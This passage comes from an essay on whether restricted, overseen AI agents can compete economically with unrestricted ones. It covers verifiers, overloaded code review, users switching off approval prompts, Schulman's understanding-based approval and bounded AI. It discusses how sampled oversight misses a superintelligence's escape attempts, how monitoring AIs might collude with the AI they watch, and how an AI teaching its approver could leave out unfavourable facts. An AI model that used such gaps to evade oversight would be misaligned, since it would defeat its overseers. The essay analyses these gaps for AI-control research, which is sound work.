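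In 2026, a writer who had used AI models for computer security revisited Yudkowsky's list and rejected his claim about checking. The models were much better at security work than the writer was, and could read a whole program and test dozens of unusual cases overnight. Yet as of April 2026, the writer could have understood almost everything they did if given an explanation. Part of their advantage came from working fast, carefully and without getting tired.

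This is some evidence that an agent can outperform its evaluator using only actions the evaluator can follow. But it is one person's experience with models that probably weren't trying to deceive anyone. The writer also noted that having a model explain everything wasn't always worthwhile. A critic of the review replied that a pivotal act would be much more complicated than finding security flaws. People might need months or years to understand a design for tiny machines that destroy AI chips, and might not have that long.

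The same discussion included a reason why restricted agents may do relatively well. Training a model by reward is easiest on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as writing software that passes tests, so models tend to become good at checkable work first. The participant who made this point considered it mostly bad news, because much of the research needed to make AI safe is hard to check.

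Few of the tasks that firms give to agents resemble a pivotal act. A restricted agent that pays invoices or repairs a web shop can be worth a lot even if Yudkowsky is right about pivotal acts. But his argument is a reason to doubt that restricted agents could also protect everyone from somebody else's unrestricted one.

### Bad actions that nobody notices in time

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined how people might limit the options of a superintelligent AI that wants to take control. The AI might use strategies that people would never have thought of, but an evaluator that checks each action could still catch these in progress. Other strategies might look harmless to people until it was too late, and checking more actions wouldn't help against them. Carlsmith doubts that people could restrict a full superintelligence with help only from fairly weak AI systems. Stronger systems would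 be better at recognising such strategies, but they might cooperate with the AI they were supposed to watch.

An evaluator could respond by refusing every action that it can't show to be harmless, as the car's safety filter does. This stops harmful strategies that people fail to recognise as harmful, as long as the evaluator's world model is right. It also stops many useful actions, which again makes it harder for restricted agents to compete with unrestricted ones.

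Oversight can fail even when people would recognise the bad actions. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an AI needs five bad actions to escape and overseers check one action in every thousand. The chance that they check none of the five is 0.999^5, or 99.5 per cent. If the escape took 1,000 bad actions, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of checking at least one. But the AI could take all 1,000 within a few minutes, while the person who has to respond to the alert is asleep.

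Checking every action before it runs closes both gaps, but it takes reviewers' time. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, the firm needs more than four full-time reviewers. It needs more than 40 if the agent is ten times as fast.

### Twice as much code for the same reviewers

Software companies already face this bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that decided in June 2025 to double the number of code changes each engineer completed per month within twelve months. It gave its engineers unlimited use of commercial AI coding tools. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026. By the tenth month, output per person had nearly doubled, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of changes as written by AI.

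He and colleagues estimated how much of this was due to AI by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using the tools, then subtracting the change in output among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started and kept rising with use. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase, and individual code changes became larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The exact effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools.

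The number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. Within months, automated reviewers covered more changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without writing a comment. The company's target counted completed changes, so it didn't measure this loss of human review.

Developers had to reverse or repair changes no more often than before. This suggests that lighter review let through few faults that anyone noticed, and a firm could reasonably question how much the human reviewers had been adding. But a hidden security flaw may go unnoticed for years, and the unchanged rates are weak evidence of how automated reviewers would handle an agent that was trying to hide something from them. The company was also unusually keen on AI, so other firms may see smaller gains.

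*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that organisations are producing more code changes than their reviewers can handle, and warns that tired reviewers may skim changes or skip them. Some developers see human review as the bottleneck that keeps firms from benefiting from AI, while others want people to stay accountable at every step. The company StrongDM acts on the first view by telling its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

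A firm can have people read some of an agent's changes and have a program check the rest. Suppose a team that used to review 100 changes a week now receives 200. If a program can check half of them, such as new values in a table of delivery times, people again have 100 to read. A restricted agent's ability to compete therefore depends partly on how much of its work the firm can turn into changes that a program can check.

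### Users who loosen their own restrictions

Restrictions also weaken where no competitor is involved. Many users of Claude Code, for example, have turned off some or all of its requests for approval. Gwern expects the same to happen with any AI that people come to trust, because they check its answers less and less before acting on them. People who stop doing a task themselves, like drivers who rely on navigation, also get worse at it and at noticing errors. He sees signs of this in the US drone programme, where a shortage of pilots and operational pressure are leading human overseers to approve decisions without properly checking them.

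A user's experience is a poor guide to whether loosening an agent's restrictions is safe. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who approves 200 commands has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous ones. A user who has seen none has had the same experience as someone whose agent never proposes anything dangerous.

An operator can prevent users from switching off a restriction, but users who find it annoying may choose another product. Restrictions that save users work are more likely to last. For example, Claude Code's sandbox cut the number of approval requests, so users who removed it would have to answer more requests or stop checking the agent's actions.

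### Approval that requires understanding

John Schulman, an AI researcher, proposes a stricter kind of approval in the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. The AI would have to ask a person for permission before taking any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or firing somebody. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "okay". The AI might first need to teach them the background and then quiz them. Schulman calls this a leash, though he admits the word doesn't quite fit because the AI itself enforces the limit.

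The proposal is meant for a future in which AI outperforms people at practically every job. Companies run by AI could then make decisions much faster than companies run by people, which would create strong incentives to hand over control to AI, even if it did what its owners intended. Schulman thinks developers can start restricting agents this way now, since it is already useful for an assistant to ask before it spends money or gives a password to another site.

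He also calls the idea deeply flawed. Because it slows things down, there would be a lot of pressure to get rid of it. He worries even more that once regulators are involved, every profession would have a reason to lobby for rules that stop AI from doing its job, and that such rules could remove many of the benefits of AI. His example is the New York subway, which he says still has conductors because their union lobbied for them.

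The quiz would probably make approval more careful, but the system would still be limited by the agent's judgement or the overseer's, whichever is weaker. The AI also writes the lesson, so it can leave out whatever would make the person say no. The method only works for rare decisions. If a person needs half an hour to understand each one, they can approve 16 in an eight-hour day, which may be enough for decisions about firing people but not for payments.

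### Agents with abilities in only one field

In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz suggests limiting an AI's abilities as well as the actions it is permitted to take. A bounded AI would be capable enough in one field to be very valuable, but too weak in others to cause a catastrophe. A laboratory assistant, for instance, could search the literature for possible drugs and design experiments to test them, but would be unable to manipulate people or copy itself to another computer. A person or a conventional program would assess each experiment for safety before it ran. Mateusz hopes that if such systems proved profitable, the leading companies might lose interest in racing to build more general ones.

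A bounded AI's effects must stay within its field, and people must be able to notice and interrupt harmful ones, so the developers need to understand the field well. Mateusz excludes fields that are both high-risk and poorly understood, including AI safety research as a whole, though a bounded system might do parts of that research that people can check. He regards AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as an existing example of a bounded AI.

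However, useful abilities are sometimes also dangerous. An agent that can repair security flaws in a program has much of the knowledge needed to introduce them. Whoever controls a bounded system also has an incentive to give it more freedom, since that often makes it more useful, and if the limits are vague, they can do so without openly breaking them. Mateusz thinks his proposal reduces these problems because it lets a bounded AI act freely within its field, but he doesn't claim it eliminates them. A reader of the proposal objected that even if the leading companies were satisfied with bounded systems, others would soon be able to build something stronger, and one of them would do so.

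Some of the evidence for the proposal is now dated. In early 2025, Mateusz pointed to the uneven abilities of models such as OpenAI's o1, which could answer doctoral-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly. In their study of code review, He and colleagues note that models released since then brought what many regarded as a large advance in coding agents. General models keep getting better at work for which somebody might otherwise have built a bounded system, so a bounded system has to be cheaper or safer to compete.

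### What could reduce the disadvantage

Cheaper proofs would let programs check more actions without slowing the agent down. If a proof costs 5 euros in computation, nobody will demand one for a payment that saves 10 euros of work, but at 5 cents the cost hardly matters. Writing the specification remains expensive, so sharing it helps. A specification that costs 20,000 euros adds 20 euros to the cost of each action if one agent uses it 1,000 times, but 2 cents if many firms use it a million times in total.

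Liability changes which harms a firm counts when it calculates whether restricting its agent is worthwhile. Suppose dropping a restriction would earn the firm an extra 3,000 euros a year but cause five more errors, each costing a customer 1,000 euros. The firm would gain 3,000 euros if it didn't have to compensate its customers, but lose 2,000 if it did. Insurance can have a similar effect before any errors happen, if the insurer charges 5,000 euros more to cover the unrestricted agent. But insurers need data on how often agents fail, which is scarce for rare disasters, and no firm could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

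A legal duty imposes the restriction on every competitor at once. Linux similarly requires every eBPF program to pass the kernel's verifier, so no developer can get ahead by skipping it. Mateusz suggests requiring developers in high-risk fields to specify the limits on a system's abilities, its safety measures and how they will keep it within its field. Such a duty wouldn't bind firms in other countries, and Schulman's worry about lobbying also applies.

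Developers could also agree among themselves. The table shows invented profits for two developers, after subtracting the cost of accidents.

| | B restricts its agents | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts its agents | A earns 9, B earns 9 | A earns 4, B earns 11 |
| A doesn't | A earns 11, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

Each developer earns more without the restriction, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both restrict their agents than if neither does. An agreement with a penalty of 3 for breaking it would solve this, since a developer who broke it alone would earn 8, compared with 9 for keeping it. The developers would need some way to detect violations, such as outside inspectors. A company can accept a large disadvantage alone for a short time, as OpenAI did when it paused tool use for 11 days, but a lasting one is harder to accept.

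Restricted agents should compete most easily where buyers already demand assurance. Railways use formal verification for train scheduling, and the designers of the F-16's recovery system had to satisfy pilots who would have switched it off after one unnecessary manoeuvre. A supplier in such a field gains little from a faster agent that nobody can check, because customers won't accept it. Payments could develop the same way, since a customer can ask for a guaranteed limit on an agent's spending. Customers would find it much harder to ask for a guarantee from an agent that negotiates with suppliers, because neither side can say in advance exactly which offers would be bad.
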